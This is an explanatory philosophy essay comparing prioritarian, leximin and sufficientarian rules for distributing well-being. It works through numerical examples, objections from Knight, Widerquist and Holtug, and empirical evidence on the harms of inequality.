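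Claims also support separability. People whom a choice doesn't affect have no claims, and it is hard to see why their well-being should strengthen or weaken other people's claims. Parfit similarly argued that research in Egyptology surely can't bear on whether it is good to have a child now, though some views make the answer depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. A ranking that violates separability has the same problem, because it can make a choice between two living people depend on the well-being of somebody long dead.

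Temkin disagrees. He asks us to imagine space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. He thinks the travellers should sacrifice more to do this if the inhabitants are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off, even when the inhabitants' level of well-being and the benefit to them are the same in both cases. Prioritarians can reply that the only difference is our regret, in the second case, that the minerals can't go to a needier planet. That explains why the cases feel different, but Temkin's claim is about how much the travellers should give up. Someone who still accepts his claim after considering the reply has a reason to reject separability.

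The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only the priority view meets the Pigou-Dalton condition, separability and continuity, among rankings that depend on well-being alone, treat people alike, and count it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses. Roughly, separability and continuity lead to adding up a score for each person. Treating people alike means using the same curve to convert each person's well-being into a score. The curve rises because gains count as improvements, and it flattens because of the Pigou-Dalton condition. These conditions don't determine how steep the curve should be.

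### Absolute priority for the worst off

Giving up separability or continuity allows other rules that favour the worse off. Generalized-Gini rules, which give up separability, multiply each person's level by a fixed weight that is largest for the worst-off person, like the formula in the example of Able, Baker and Rick. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, plan A scores 280, plan B 334 and plan C 250, so the rule agrees with most of the priority curves here.

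Maximin, which researchers have also used as an objective for training language models, ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person. It therefore ranks plan C, with 25, above plan B, with 16, and plan A, with 4. It also ranks plan C equally with an outcome in which one person has 25 and the other three have 50 each. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and so on. Leximin meets the Pigou-Dalton condition and separability but fails continuity. For example, it ranks (25, 100) above (25, 50) but ranks (24.99, 100) below (25, 50).

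Even very steep priority curves differ from leximin. Suppose the alternative to plan C gave one person 24 units and the other three 100 each. At γ = 4 the alternative is better, because three gains of 75 outweigh one person's loss of 1. Under leximin, plan C is still better, and would be even if the other three stood to gain a million units each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests leximin with a medical case. Darsh and everyone in a large group have the same serious chronic illness, but Darsh also gets tension headaches, which makes him slightly worse off than the others. A pill can either stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin requires treating the headaches, no matter how many people the pill could cure. That seems reason enough to reject leximin as a general rule for ranking outcomes.

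A prioritarian would cure the group, but the same reasoning lets enough small benefits outweigh one great harm, as they can in Scanlon's example of Jones and the football match. Suppose rescuing Jones would raise his level from 10 to 20, while the interruption would lower each viewer's from 50 to 49.99. On the total view, it takes 1,000 viewers to balance the rescue. On the priority view, it takes about 12,500 at γ = 2 and about 182,000 at γ = 4. Leximin would rescue Jones however large the audience. Changing the steepness of the curve won't make it possible both to rescue Jones whatever the audience and to cure the group rather than treat Darsh. Doing both requires a rule based partly on how much each individual stands to gain or lose.

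A rule can violate continuity without giving anyone absolute priority, which would put their slightest gain ahead of everything else. For example, we could rank outcomes with one priority curve and use a second curve only to break ties. This rule would differ from an ordinary priority view only when outcomes are exactly tied, so the distinction between rejecting absolute priority and accepting continuity matters more for the theorem than for choosing a plan.

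Rawls's difference principle resembles maximin but has a narrower purpose. It requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Parfit lists three restrictions on it: it applies to the basic structure of society, it operates alongside principles that protect equal liberty and equality of opportunity, and it concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not any particular individual. Darsh's headaches are therefore not an objection to the principle, and it doesn't directly rank the three plans.

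Parfit thinks absolute priority is still too extreme if all we care about is how well off people are, because it is then hard to see why a tiny gain to the worst-off group should outweigh every gain to everyone else, however large. He suggests a defence, drawing on the political philosopher Brian Barry, that reintroduces equality. Since nobody deserves their natural talents or the resources they are born near, we start from equal shares. We then allow any inequality that doesn't make the worst off worse off, which in effect gives them a veto. This is a better argument for putting the worst off first than anything in the priority view, but only people who think equality matters can use it.

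### What the curve is applied to

Every example so far has taken the well-being numbers as given. Broome doubts that the priority view is even intelligible, and the doubt has most force against this assumption. A prioritarian says that one of two equal-sized benefits matters more. A critic can ask what makes them equal, and suggest that the one that matters more is simply larger. The priority view would then be the total view on a better scale, as in the earlier example of replacing well-being numbers with their square roots.

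Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, observes that Parfit assumes benefits have sizes without saying what measures them. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, argues that it is difficult to say precisely what prioritarianism claims, and calls this the "content problem". Greaves distinguishes two theories that prioritarians have offered in response. One treats the quantity of well-being as a basic notion that we already understand. The other, which Greaves calls technical prioritarianism, applies the curve to utilities that come from comparing gambles.

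The technical theory clearly differs from the total view. Suppose that, for each of two people, 5 units for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or nothing. The total view is indifferent between giving them 5 units each and giving one of them 10 and the other none. Adding the square roots of each person's units gives 4.5 for the equal split and 3.2 for the unequal one. The square roots cannot be the real utilities, because the gambles have already fixed the scale. But when only one person is at stake, the theory can favor a gamble that is worse for that person, an objection that Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have pressed.

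The basic notion avoids tying well-being to gambles, but it needs examples to give it content. In a later defence of the view, as Otsuka reports, Parfit stipulated that each extra year of life was an equal benefit. Suppose we can give 10 more years to someone who would otherwise die at 30, or 11 more to someone who would otherwise die at 70. A prioritarian can call the 11 years the larger benefit and still choose to help the younger person. A utilitarian making the same choice must say that years after 30 benefit a person more than years after 70, which is a claim about what makes a life go well and can be debated without discussing distribution.

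The two positions rest on different claims, so they are not the same view. But the charge that they are does show that γ means nothing until we have chosen a measure of well-being. It is therefore incomplete to instruct someone to give the worse off priority at γ = 2 without specifying what the numbers measure and where zero is.

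## Guaranteeing everyone enough

On the priority view, it always matters slightly more to benefit the worse off of two people, however well off they both are. In 1987, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued instead that what matters morally about money is that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. If everyone had enough, Frankfurt thought, it would be "of no moral consequence" that some people were richer. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, quotes Frankfurt's definition, on which people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than they have.

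Frankfurt also thought that concern for equality does harm, because people who compare their incomes with other people's stop asking what they themselves care about. But Benbaji points out in *Sufficiency or Priority?* that this isn't an argument against the priority view, which attaches no importance to gaps between people.

The philosopher Paula Casal later separated two claims in views like Frankfurt's. The positive thesis is that it matters that people live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that further distributive requirements, such as equality and priority, are irrelevant, at least once everyone has enough.

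Hardly anyone rejects the positive thesis, but people can accept it for reasons unrelated to sufficiency. In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight imagines that people need 100 pills to be free of severe pain, and that extra pills are merely decorative. Utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians would all want everyone to have 100. To differ from these views, a sufficiency view must hold that the threshold matters in itself, even when a gain just below it adds no more to a person's well-being than a gain just above it. The negative thesis is more controversial because it implies that even very large inequalities among people who have enough are unimportant.

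### Compassion and the shift thesis

Roger Crisp defends a threshold by imagining an impartial spectator who takes up the position of each person affected by a choice. The spectator feels compassion for people who are badly off, and more of it the worse off they are, but feels none for people whose lives are good enough, even if other people's lives are better. Crisp concludes that priority for the worse off should end at the same point.

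Two of Crisp's examples support this. In the first, we can give fine wine to 10 rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people in Beverly Hills, and each recipient would gain two units of well-being. Crisp thinks it would be absurd to favour the 10 because they are worse off. In the second, we can relieve a small group's serious pain or give a very good chocolate to each member of a huge, well-off group. Crisp would relieve the pain however many chocolates we could give.

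Benbaji argues that the Beverly Hills case supports only a weak version of sufficiency, on which priority fades gradually and reaches zero at the threshold. The priority curve would flatten up to that point and then continue as a straight line. The case doesn't rule out an ordinary priority curve either, because at γ = 2 the priority view would favour the 10 rich people only if the super-rich were more than about 32 times as well off. The chocolates are a harder problem for the priority view, because enough of them would outweigh the pain. Crisp therefore gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below the threshold.

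In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) keeps the threshold but drops the negative thesis. According to the shift thesis, our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough, but don't disappear. For example, we may have an especially strong reason to make sure people have enough autonomy to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Once they have it, that reason is satisfied, though more autonomy may still be good for them. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields's position on inequality above the threshold as agnostic, not indifferent.

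Shields also describes the shift in terms of weight, with the rate at which further benefits lose importance changing abruptly at the threshold. A priority curve with a bend could also show this change. The shift thesis therefore adds something to the priority view only if a reason, like the one about autonomy, explains why the bend comes where it does.

### Four versions of the rule

Timmer notes that giving priority to people below the threshold can mean two things. We might favour any benefit to someone who is below it, or only benefits that lift someone over it. The main rules differ on this, and on what to do above the threshold:

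- The head-count rule maximizes the number of people who have enough.
- The least-shortfall rule adds up how far each person below the threshold is from reaching it, and makes that sum as small as possible.
- Crisp's rule gives absolute priority to nontrivial benefits for people below the threshold, and gives those benefits more weight the worse off the recipients are. Nobody above the threshold has priority, and Crisp suggests maximizing the total there.
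- A fourth rule, which Knight attributes to Campbell Brown, also gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, but it continues to favour the worse off among people above it.

We can apply Crisp's rule with a priority function g. For each person below the threshold t, we calculate g(t) − g(w), where w is that person's well-being. The sum of these differences is the weighted shortfall. The outcome with the smallest weighted shortfall is best, and the total above the threshold breaks ties. With a threshold of 25 and the square root as g, the three plans compare as follows.

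| | Plan A (4, 16, 36, 144) | Plan B (16, 36, 49, 64) | Plan C (25, 25, 25, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have enough | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total shortfall | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Weighted shortfall | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Crisp's rule and the other three rules all pick plan C. A different curve wouldn't change this, because C is the only plan that leaves nobody short. Moving from B to C gives the first person 9 units and takes 74 from the other three people, but the rules would still pick C if it took 74 million.

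How a rule treats people above the threshold matters only when outcomes tie below it. If 4 units were enough, all three plans would give everyone enough. Plan A would then be best under Crisp's rule because it has the largest total, while plan B would be best under Brown's if that rule used the square root.

If the threshold were 26, the head-count rule would rank plan C last, because nobody would have enough under it. The other rules would still rank C first, since each person would be only one unit short.

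### Upward transfers and lifeboats

The head-count rule has a worse problem. Suppose the threshold is 25, one person has 24 units and another has 2. We can raise the first person to 25 or the second to 20. The head-count rule favours raising the first person by one unit over raising the second by 18, because only the first would then have enough. The least-shortfall rule favours helping the second person, which leaves a combined shortfall of 6 instead of 23. Crisp's rule supports the same choice more strongly, because it gives more weight to the worse-off person's gain.

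The head-count rule would even take a unit from the person at 2 and give it to the person at 24. Moving from (24, 2) to (25, 1) increases the number of people who have enough, so the rule counts it as an improvement. Dale Dorsey, who defends a head-count rule, calls such cases upward transfers, and they are the opposite of the transfers that the Pigou-Dalton condition favours. In Timmer's example, a dying patient can't reach the threshold, and the rule favours benefiting someone well above it over prolonging the patient's life by a minute. That seems indefensible for a view that begins with concern for people who don't have enough.

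The best defence of the head-count rule comes from lifeboat cases, where there isn't enough for everyone to survive and sharing equally would kill them all. Cato and Chung (2023), in *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*, argue that such cases count against Crisp's rule. Suppose two people each need 10 units of food to live and there are only 10. If we apply Crisp's rule to food, it recommends giving them 5 units each, because gains matter most when a person has least, and both die. The head-count rule recommends giving all 10 units to one person, who survives.

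This objection confuses resources with well-being. If 5 units of food can't keep anyone alive, they may do a person no more good than none. Crisp's rule, applied to well-being, then favours giving all the food to one person. Ben Davies similarly replies that the rule can take into account the much larger benefit of being saved. But if the numbers measure well-being from the start, it isn't obvious that one person should have 25 units and the other nothing when each could have 12.5.

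Cato and Chung consider how a sufficiency rule could take account of the benefit of reaching the threshold. Their formula amounts to a penalty with two parts:

Penalty = weighted shortfall + b × (number of people below the threshold).

The number b is the extra moral value of getting one person to the threshold. At b = 0, the formula is the part of Crisp's rule that applies below the threshold, and as b grows the formula approaches the head-count rule. With a threshold of 25 and the square root as g, the formula favours giving one person 25 units over giving two people 12.5 each if b is above about 2.1. It favours raising someone from 24 to 25 over raising someone else from 2 to 20 if b is above about 3. Setting b to 2.5 therefore means saving one person in the lifeboat while still helping the person at 2 rather than the person at 24.

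However, a value of 2.5 would also favour raising someone from 24 to 25 over raising someone else from 10 to 15. The last step to the threshold, however small, would count for as much as the gain from 6.25 to just below 25. Cato and Chung prove that any b above zero violates continuity for this reason. They also object that choosing b because it gives the right answer in lifeboat cases assumes what the rule was supposed to explain.

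### The cost of absolute priority

Crisp's rule avoids upward transfers, but it keeps absolute priority for people below the threshold. Knight's excessiveness objection is that this priority can require unjustly large sacrifices to give people enough. Knight sets the threshold at 100 and describes four kinds of excess.

The simplest objection concerns the size of a benefit. Suppose we can give one person 200 units and another 99, or give them 100 each. Absolute priority for people below the threshold favours 100 each, so one person loses 100 units for the other to gain one. Crisp could answer that a single unit is trivial. Knight replies that some tiny increase must then turn a trivial benefit, which counts for almost nothing, into one that outweighs every possible benefit above the threshold. Dividing well-being into several capabilities, each with its own threshold, makes the problem worse,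 because a slight shortfall in any one of them would take the same absolute priority.

The number of people makes no difference either. Absolute priority favours giving eleven people 100 units each over giving ten of them 200 and the other 99, and it would still do so if the ten were ten billion. Crisp's supporters can point to the chocolates, where ignoring numbers seems right. Knight answers with the example of replacing a shabby airport terminal. A new one would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and pleasanter surroundings, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Knight thinks we could justifiably build it. The parallel is imperfect because each construction worker faces only a small risk, while the people in pain are certain to suffer without help.

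The chocolates example doesn't support Crisp's threshold very well. In the earlier case, Jones is in severe pain while a huge audience watches football. We can suppose that rescuing him raises him from 10 units to 20 and takes half a unit from each viewer, and that this loss isn't trivial. With a threshold of 25 and the square root as g, the losses of 26 viewers at 24 units are enough to outweigh Jones's gain. But if the viewers have 26 units each, no number of them is enough. If we think Jones should be rescued however large the audience, our reason must be how little each viewer loses. Benbaji likewise argues that principles other than absolute priority better explain our reaction to the chocolates.

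Knight's third case is about responsibility. Half the population work hard at socially useful jobs and deserve 200 units each, while the other half burn down their own houses and deserve 90. Absolute priority favours giving the hard workers 100 and the arsonists 200 over giving the hard workers 200 and the arsonists 99. This will trouble only the many people who think desert or responsibility should affect what people get.

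In the last case, the alternatives are (200, 200, 99) and (300, 100, 100). Absolute priority requires the second, although it takes 100 units from one well-off person and gives them to another. Brown's rule doesn't prevent this, because under it the distribution of benefits above the threshold matters only after everyone below has been dealt with. The total view also favours the second alternative, by 500 to 499, so someone who accepts Crisp's negative thesis has no reason to object to this result. But the case shows that adding priority above the threshold makes little difference as long as anyone remains below.

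Some defenders of a threshold accept that it can require giving up large benefits for small ones. Robert Huseby calls this the problem of waste and observes that equality and maximin can require the same. He is right, but this is equally a reason to reject those principles in their absolute forms.

Lasse Nielsen instead questions the numbers. An example with 200 and 99 assumes that people can always have more of whatever matters, but perhaps someone who fully controls their own life can't gain any more control. If the threshold marks that point, nobody has anything above it to lose. Cato and Chung reply that a value can level off without a jump. Autonomy might rise steadily with resources and then stop rising, so the last step would matter no more than the one before. Nielsen also leaves out other benefits. People who have all the autonomy they can use may still become happier or healthier,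 and we would have to decide how much of that to give up for a slight gain in somebody else's autonomy.

### Hard cases and the social maximum

A guaranteed minimum sounds affordable, at least in a rich society. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that under absolute priority it could use up everything above the minimum. The argument relies on three assumptions about the world, which Widerquist considers uncontroversial:

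1. We can give every healthy person enough income.
2. We can't prevent every illness, injury or crime that leaves someone without enough, even by spending all we have.
3. Spending more on prevention and treatment will always help some of the people affected.

Lowering the speed limit by one mile per hour would cost well-off drivers a little time and slightly reduce the number of people killed or seriously injured. If no number of small inconveniences can outweigh one such injury, we must lower the limit. The same argument applies to the next mile per hour, and the next. We can stop only when the roads are perfectly safe, there are no cars left, or a further cut would damage the economy enough to push more people below the threshold than it saved. Crisp's chocolates raise the same problem, because delivering them causes road accidents.

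Small losses to people above the threshold can add up. Suppose 1,000 people have 50 units each, and rare diseases leave other people at 20. Treating one patient raises that person to 25, the threshold, and takes a tenth of a unit from each of the 1,000. Absolute priority requires treatment to continue until the 250th patient, when the 1,000 are down to 25 themselves. Crisp's exception for trivial benefits doesn't apply, because each patient gains five units. Under a steep priority curve (γ = 4), treatment would stop after about 30 patients, leaving the 1,000 at roughly 47 units each.

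Widerquist considers some ways to avoid this problem. A sufficiency view could cover only low income, but it is hard to see why being too poor to have enough should matter more than being too ill. It could also use two thresholds, with strong priority up to the lower one and no concern for distribution above the higher one. But if people below the higher threshold have absolute priority over people above it, the higher threshold becomes the new maximum. If gains between the two thresholds can outweigh gains below the lower one, enough small benefits to people who already have the minimum can outweigh bringing someone up to it.

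The conclusion that nothing will be left above the threshold is probably too strong. If people couldn't keep anything above it, many would work less, and there would be less to spend on the sick. A sufficiency rule could therefore let some people have more than enough as an incentive to work. Widerquist thinks this is harder for sufficientarians to accept than for followers of Rawls, but Crisp's rule allows it when it reduces the shortfall. The only justification for letting anyone have more than enough would still be that it helped people below the threshold.

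Christopher Freiman's version of sufficiency is a more direct reply. As Timmer reports, Freiman gives gains in sufficiency extra weight but allows large enough gains in other values to outweigh them. This can prevent the minimum from becoming a maximum, depending on the weight. In the example, each treatment gives a patient 5 units and takes a total of 100 from everyone else. We should treat all 250 patients if a unit below the threshold counts for 21 times as much as a unit above it, but none of them if it counts for 19 times as much. Real diseases differ in how much they cost to treat, so with a fixed weight we would fund the cheaper treatments and not the others. But if we think people should give up less as they get closer to the threshold themselves, we also need a priority curve above it.

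### Weighted sufficiency

Replacing absolute priority with extra weight also answers Knight's objections, if the weight isn't too large. Knight considers a rule on which each unit below a threshold of 100 counts for 101 and each unit above it counts for 1. The weighted total is 20,199 for (200, 99) and 20,200 for (100, 100), so (100, 100) still ranks higher, which Knight finds excessive. With any weight below 100, (200, 99) would rank higher.

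With a threshold of 25, the weight determines which of the three plans is best. Plan A provides 70 units below the threshold and 130 above it, plan B provides 91 and 74, and plan C provides 100 and none. If k is the weight of a unit below the threshold, the scores are:

- Plan A: 70k + 130
- Plan B: 91k + 74
- Plan C: 100k

Plan A is best if k is less than about 2.7, plan B if k is between 2.7 and 8.2, and plan C if k is higher, so this rule, like the priority view, can justify any of the plans. It is in effect a priority view whose curve is two straight lines meeting at the threshold. It satisfies continuity but violates the Pigou-Dalton condition, because it counts a transfer between two people on the same side of the threshold as neither better nor worse.

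Knight prefers a broader theory that balances sufficiency against the total, priority for the worse off, and responsibility. Such a theory can avoid all four kinds of excess, but it is harder to specify because it needs a priority curve, a threshold, and a weight for the threshold relative to the curve. Someone who already accepts the priority view needs a reason to add the last two. The numerical comparison isn't such a reason, because an ordinary priority curve also ranks plan B higher over a wide range of weights.

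### A floor that can yield

A floor constraint is simpler. It rules out any plan that leaves someone below a set level, then selects the remaining plan that maximizes something else, such as the total. A floor of 4 allows all three plans and selects A. A floor of 16 selects B, and a floor of 25 selects C.

None of the plans satisfies a floor of 30, so the constraint needs a fallback. The choice of fallback matters a great deal:

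- If we drop the floor and maximize the total, we choose plan A, which leaves the first person with 4.
- If we minimize the total shortfall, we choose plan B, which falls short by 14, compared with 20 for C and 40 for A.
- If we lower the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach, we choose plan C.

Dropping the floor altogether is hard to defend. If we raised it from 25 to 30, presumably out of greater concern for the badly off, we would switch from the plan that is best for the worst-off person to the one that is worst for them. And if a single patient were incurable, we would have no duty to the people we could cure. Minimizing the shortfall avoids this, but it brings back absolute priority and therefore Widerquist's problem.

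A more promising floor would make exceptions when meeting it would require too great a sacrifice, as well as when meeting it is impossible. Timmer mentions a rule that we must eliminate shortfalls unless this would greatly reduce the well-being of people above the threshold. Rawls similarly suggested, in a passage that Knight cites, that society's other essential expenses limit how much it should spend on health care. A floor of this kind could guarantee treatment for ordinary illnesses without requiring us to spend everything on the rarest ones. However, we would have to decide how great a sacrifice is too great, which requires comparing gains below the threshold with losses above it, as weighted sufficiency does.

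### Prospect utilitarianism

In 2017, Hun Chung proposed a different alternative, prospect utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's scores. Each person's score depends on how far their resources are above or below a threshold, where the score is zero. Chung took the shape of the curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Each extra unit of resources adds more than the one before until the person reaches the threshold, and less than the one before after that. Losses count for more than equal gains.

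One curve with this shape gives someone x units above the threshold a score of √x, and someone x units below it −2√x. In the lifeboat with 10 units of food, giving one person everything scores about −6.3 and sharing equally scores about −8.9, so we should save one person. In Knight's case, (200, 99) scores 8 and (100, 100) scores 0, so we shouldn't take 100 units from one person to give the other a single unit. The curve has no jump at the threshold, and inequality between rich people matters less and less as they get richer. Cato and Chung argue that the theory therefore keeps what is attractive about sufficiency without giving up continuity.

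This curve still leads to some upward transfers, though. With a threshold of 25 units of resources, raising someone from 2 to 20 counts for more on this curve than raising someone else from 24 to 25. But raising the second person from 24 to 25 counts for more than raising the first from 2 to 10. Any curve that gets steeper toward the threshold will produce some choices like this.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the curve represents. If a few more units do very little for the well-being of someone who has almost nothing, as with food in the lifeboat, the theory is just the total view with a particular account of how resources affect well-being. We could accept that account and still give extra weight to the worse off when adding up well-being. But Cato and Chung describe the curve as measuring how much a benefit contributes to the value of the whole distribution. On that reading,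 the same benefit can matter less morally when it goes to someone further below the threshold, which is the opposite of what Crisp's appeal to compassion supports.

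## Whether inequality above the threshold matters

A pure sufficiency view accepts the negative thesis, that no further distributive requirement applies once everyone has enough. The indifference objection challenges this thesis. Suppose everyone in a town has more than enough, and building a park requires reducing one person's well-being by 10 units. The town can choose a person with 40 units or a person with 400. If 25 units is enough, both people will still have enough either way, so a pure sufficiency view has no objection to choosing the worse-off person. As *Why not More Equality?* reports, Shields rejects the negative thesis partly because it gives no grounds for condemning regressive policies like this or huge inequalities among people who have enough.

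The objection is stronger against some sufficiency views than others. Suppose the park costs $10,000, and each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Someone with $100,000 would then lose about ten times as much well-being by paying for it as someone with $1 million. Under Crisp's rule, which maximizes total well-being above the threshold, the millionaire should pay. Frankfurt's view gives no reason to prefer this. But if the person at 40 and the person at 400 would each lose 10 units of well-being, Crisp's rule gives no reason to place the burden on one rather than the other. If the person at 400 would lose 11 units instead, the rule would require placing it on the person at 40.

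Knight credits Casal and Temkin with two other cases. In both, everyone has enough but some people are much better off, in one case merely because of the families they were born into and in the other because of racial or religious discrimination. A sufficientarian can condemn the discrimination without giving up the negative thesis, since it is wrong to treat people as inferiors whatever they end up with. The family case is harder, because the people with less still have enough and may not have been treated as inferiors. If it is unfair that they have so much less, the unfairness must lie in the distribution itself.

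According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concluded that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them. The objection therefore doesn't challenge the positive thesis. It also doesn't apply to Brown's rule, which still favours the worse off among people who have enough.

### Living to 100 or to 300

Crisp's example of fine wine for the rich and the super-rich makes inequality above the threshold look trivial. The philosopher Nils Holtug devised a case with much more at stake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, everyone alive has the same well-being at any given time, so lifetime well-being is proportional to length of life. In one outcome, half the population lives for 300 years and the other half for 100. In the other, everyone lives for 200 years. A 100-year life contains exactly enough well-being to reach the threshold.

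We can get from the first outcome to the second by pairing each long-lived person with a short-lived one and moving a year of life at a time. After 100 moves, both live for 200 years. Each move is a Pigou-Dalton transfer. Every move makes things better on the priority view, but none does on Crisp's rule, because nobody ever falls below the threshold and the total never changes.

Holtug thinks the equal outcome is better, and that we would have reason to choose it if we were distributing a life-prolonging drug. The disagreement is sharper if sharing the drug equally wastes a little of it, so that everyone lives for 199 years. Crisp's rule then requires the unequal distribution, because its total is higher. On the priority view with γ = 2, sharing the drug equally is better as long as everyone lives for more than 150 years.

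If we would share the drug, then our concern for distribution doesn't stop at 100 years. That concern could be for equality or for the worse off, since both favour 200 years each. The case also depends on the assumption that a third century of life would be as rewarding as a second, which is hard to keep in mind. We may suspect that it would be less rewarding. If so, sharing the drug would produce more well-being, and even the total view would recommend it.

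A defender of Crisp could instead say that we feel compassion for people who die at 100 when others live to 300, so 100 years isn't enough in their world. But Holtug's case can be adapted to any threshold. If 1,000 years were enough, we could compare a world where some people live 3,000 years and others 1,000 with a world where everyone lives 2,000. The inequality may bother us less in that case, which would be some evidence for Crisp. It would also be a problem for the priority curves used so far, which depend only on how many times longer one life is than another. At γ = 2, they would still favour equal lives of any length over 1,500 years to the unequal ones. However, a curve that gradually straightened out would also explain why our concern fades, without needing a threshold.

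The defender could instead say that we prefer the equal outcome because it is fair, not out of compassion. This protects Crisp's account of compassion, but then compassion can't be the whole basis of distributive justice.

Crisp also suspects that envy motivates hostility to inequality among well-off people. *Why not More Equality?* replies that a judgement can be correct even if it comes from a bad attitude. It also warns that people who already have more than enough, including most professional philosophers, may be biased the other way, because they benefit from a principle that ignores inequality above the threshold. Neither suspicion settles whether such inequality matters. Someone who belonged to neither half of Holtug's population would have no reason to envy anyone, and might still prefer that everyone live for 200 years.

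### Accepting the result or changing the view

Some sufficientarians accept the negative thesis but make "enough" very demanding. Axelsen and Nielsen argue in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in central aspects of human life. These include health, housing, education, political freedom and respectful social relations. This deals with Casal's discrimination case, because people who face racial discrimination lack respectful social relations and so don't have enough. It doesn't obviously help with the lifespan case. If people who live to 100 are free from duress, Axelsen and Nielsen must say that we have no reason of justice to share the drug.

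Another reply is to raise the threshold until the inequalities above it no longer seem to matter. With a threshold of 25, Crisp's rule ranks plan C first. With a threshold of 150, nobody would have enough under any of the three plans. If g is the square root, the rule would then rank them exactly as the priority view does, with plan B first. According to Benbaji, sufficiency and priority views differ over the level of well-being at which priority ends, and prioritarians place it at a level nobody could exceed. Raising the threshold therefore answers the objection by removing most of what makes a sufficiency view distinctive.

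Shields drops the negative thesis instead. On the shift thesis, charging the person at 40 for the park may still be unjust, but we can't tell from the thesis alone, because it is compatible with many principles above the threshold. With a threshold of 4, which all three plans meet, the choice among them would depend entirely on which principle we added. *Why not More Equality?* calls the result a distinctive but partial view of justice, which needs a second principle to complete it.

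Frankfurt holds that inequality above the threshold isn't unjust. Shields is agnostic about it, and an agnostic either doesn't know whether it is unjust or declines to say. Frankfurt's view implies that charging the person at 40 for the park is no worse than charging the person at 400, whereas an agnostic has no answer about who should pay.

*Why not More Equality?* suggests some practical reasons for stopping at the threshold. Deprivation is more urgent than inequality among the well off, more people would probably accept a decent minimum than an ideal of equality, and a duty to help anyone who is deprived gives clear guidance. These are good reasons for dealing with deprivation first. But we can't postpone the question of inequality above the threshold until everyone has enough, because many services in rich countries already provide benefits above most proposed thresholds. A city deciding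 which neighbourhood gets a library, for example, has to distribute such benefits somehow, and remaining agnostic about that question doesn't help it choose.

### Whether the numbers are empty

Nielsen's point that what matters may have a maximum also applies to the park and the lifespans. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, report that Nielsen accuses critics who ignore this of a "numbers fallacy". If the threshold marks the maximum, nobody can have ten times as much of the relevant value as someone who has enough, so figures such as 40 and 400 are "empty". Some values may even be all-or-nothing.

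Cato and Chung reply that a value can level off without a jump. This addresses continuity but doesn't answer the indifference objection, because it doesn't show that there is anything left to distribute above the threshold.

Knight's defence of numerical examples is more useful here. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, things people must be able to do or be, and Knight argues that people can have more or less of each. The first is life, which we naturally measure in years. The numbers in Holtug's case therefore have meaning, since 300 years of life are more than 100 on any view.

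Nielsen could point out that Nussbaum asks only for a life of normal length, and deny that additional years are a matter of justice. Davies similarly holds that people who have all they can have of the relevant values may still become better off, but not in a way that concerns justice. This position is consistent, but it restates the negative thesis without giving someone who would share the drug a reason to accept it. The inheritance case doesn't need numbers, because we can describe two people who both have enough, one of whom inherits a far better life, without measuring the difference.

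### When inequality does harm

Holtug's case and the park isolate inequality from its effects. Outside such examples, large inequalities may harm people's health, status or political influence. Frankfurt can object to these effects, because he claims only that inequality isn't bad in itself, and he accepts that extreme inequality may threaten democracy. Deveaux (2017) argues in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms* that the harms are too widespread and lasting to treat as side effects, and that some of them affect people well above any plausible income threshold.

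The Whitehall studies of British civil servants are the most important evidence that inequality above the threshold matters. The first began in 1967 and followed more than 18,000 people. Men in the lower grades had three times the rate of heart disease of those in the highest grade, and a significant difference remained after researchers adjusted for age, smoking and obesity. A second study, of more than 10,000 men and women, also found that lower job status predicted a much higher risk. Poverty couldn't explain these differences, since all the civil servants earned well above the poverty line. The researchers attributed them to chronic stress and a lack of control at work.

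These findings are good evidence that low rank in a hierarchy can harm people with adequate incomes, but weaker evidence that unequal incomes cause the harm. Giving the lower grades a pay rise might not reduce their stress if they still had no say over their work. Deveaux replies that status hierarchies and low control at work are themselves part of high economic inequality. But Deveaux also cites the economist Angus Deaton's argument that rank can protect health in prisons and the military, where incomes differ little. If Deaton is right, a policy aimed only at incomes may miss the cause of the harm.

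Comparisons between countries address income inequality more directly, but they are harder to interpret. Critics accuse Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, who made the best-known comparisons, of choosing countries that suit their argument and neglecting other influences, such as education and public spending on health. Also, if an extra $1,000 improves a poor person's health more than a rich person's, a country with unequal incomes will have worse average health than an equal country with the same average income. This is true even if nobody's health depends on what anyone else earns. A sufficientarian could then attribute the worse health to poverty rather than inequality.

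Studies that use data on individuals can partly separate these explanations. One that Deveaux cites found that, in rich countries, people reported worse health when others of their age had higher incomes. It estimated that reducing income inequality in the United Kingdom to the Danish level would be associated with a rise of 5 percentage points, from about 47 percent, in the share of people reporting very good health. That is a substantial difference, but it is based on self-reported health, and a correlation doesn't guarantee that reducing inequality would produce it.

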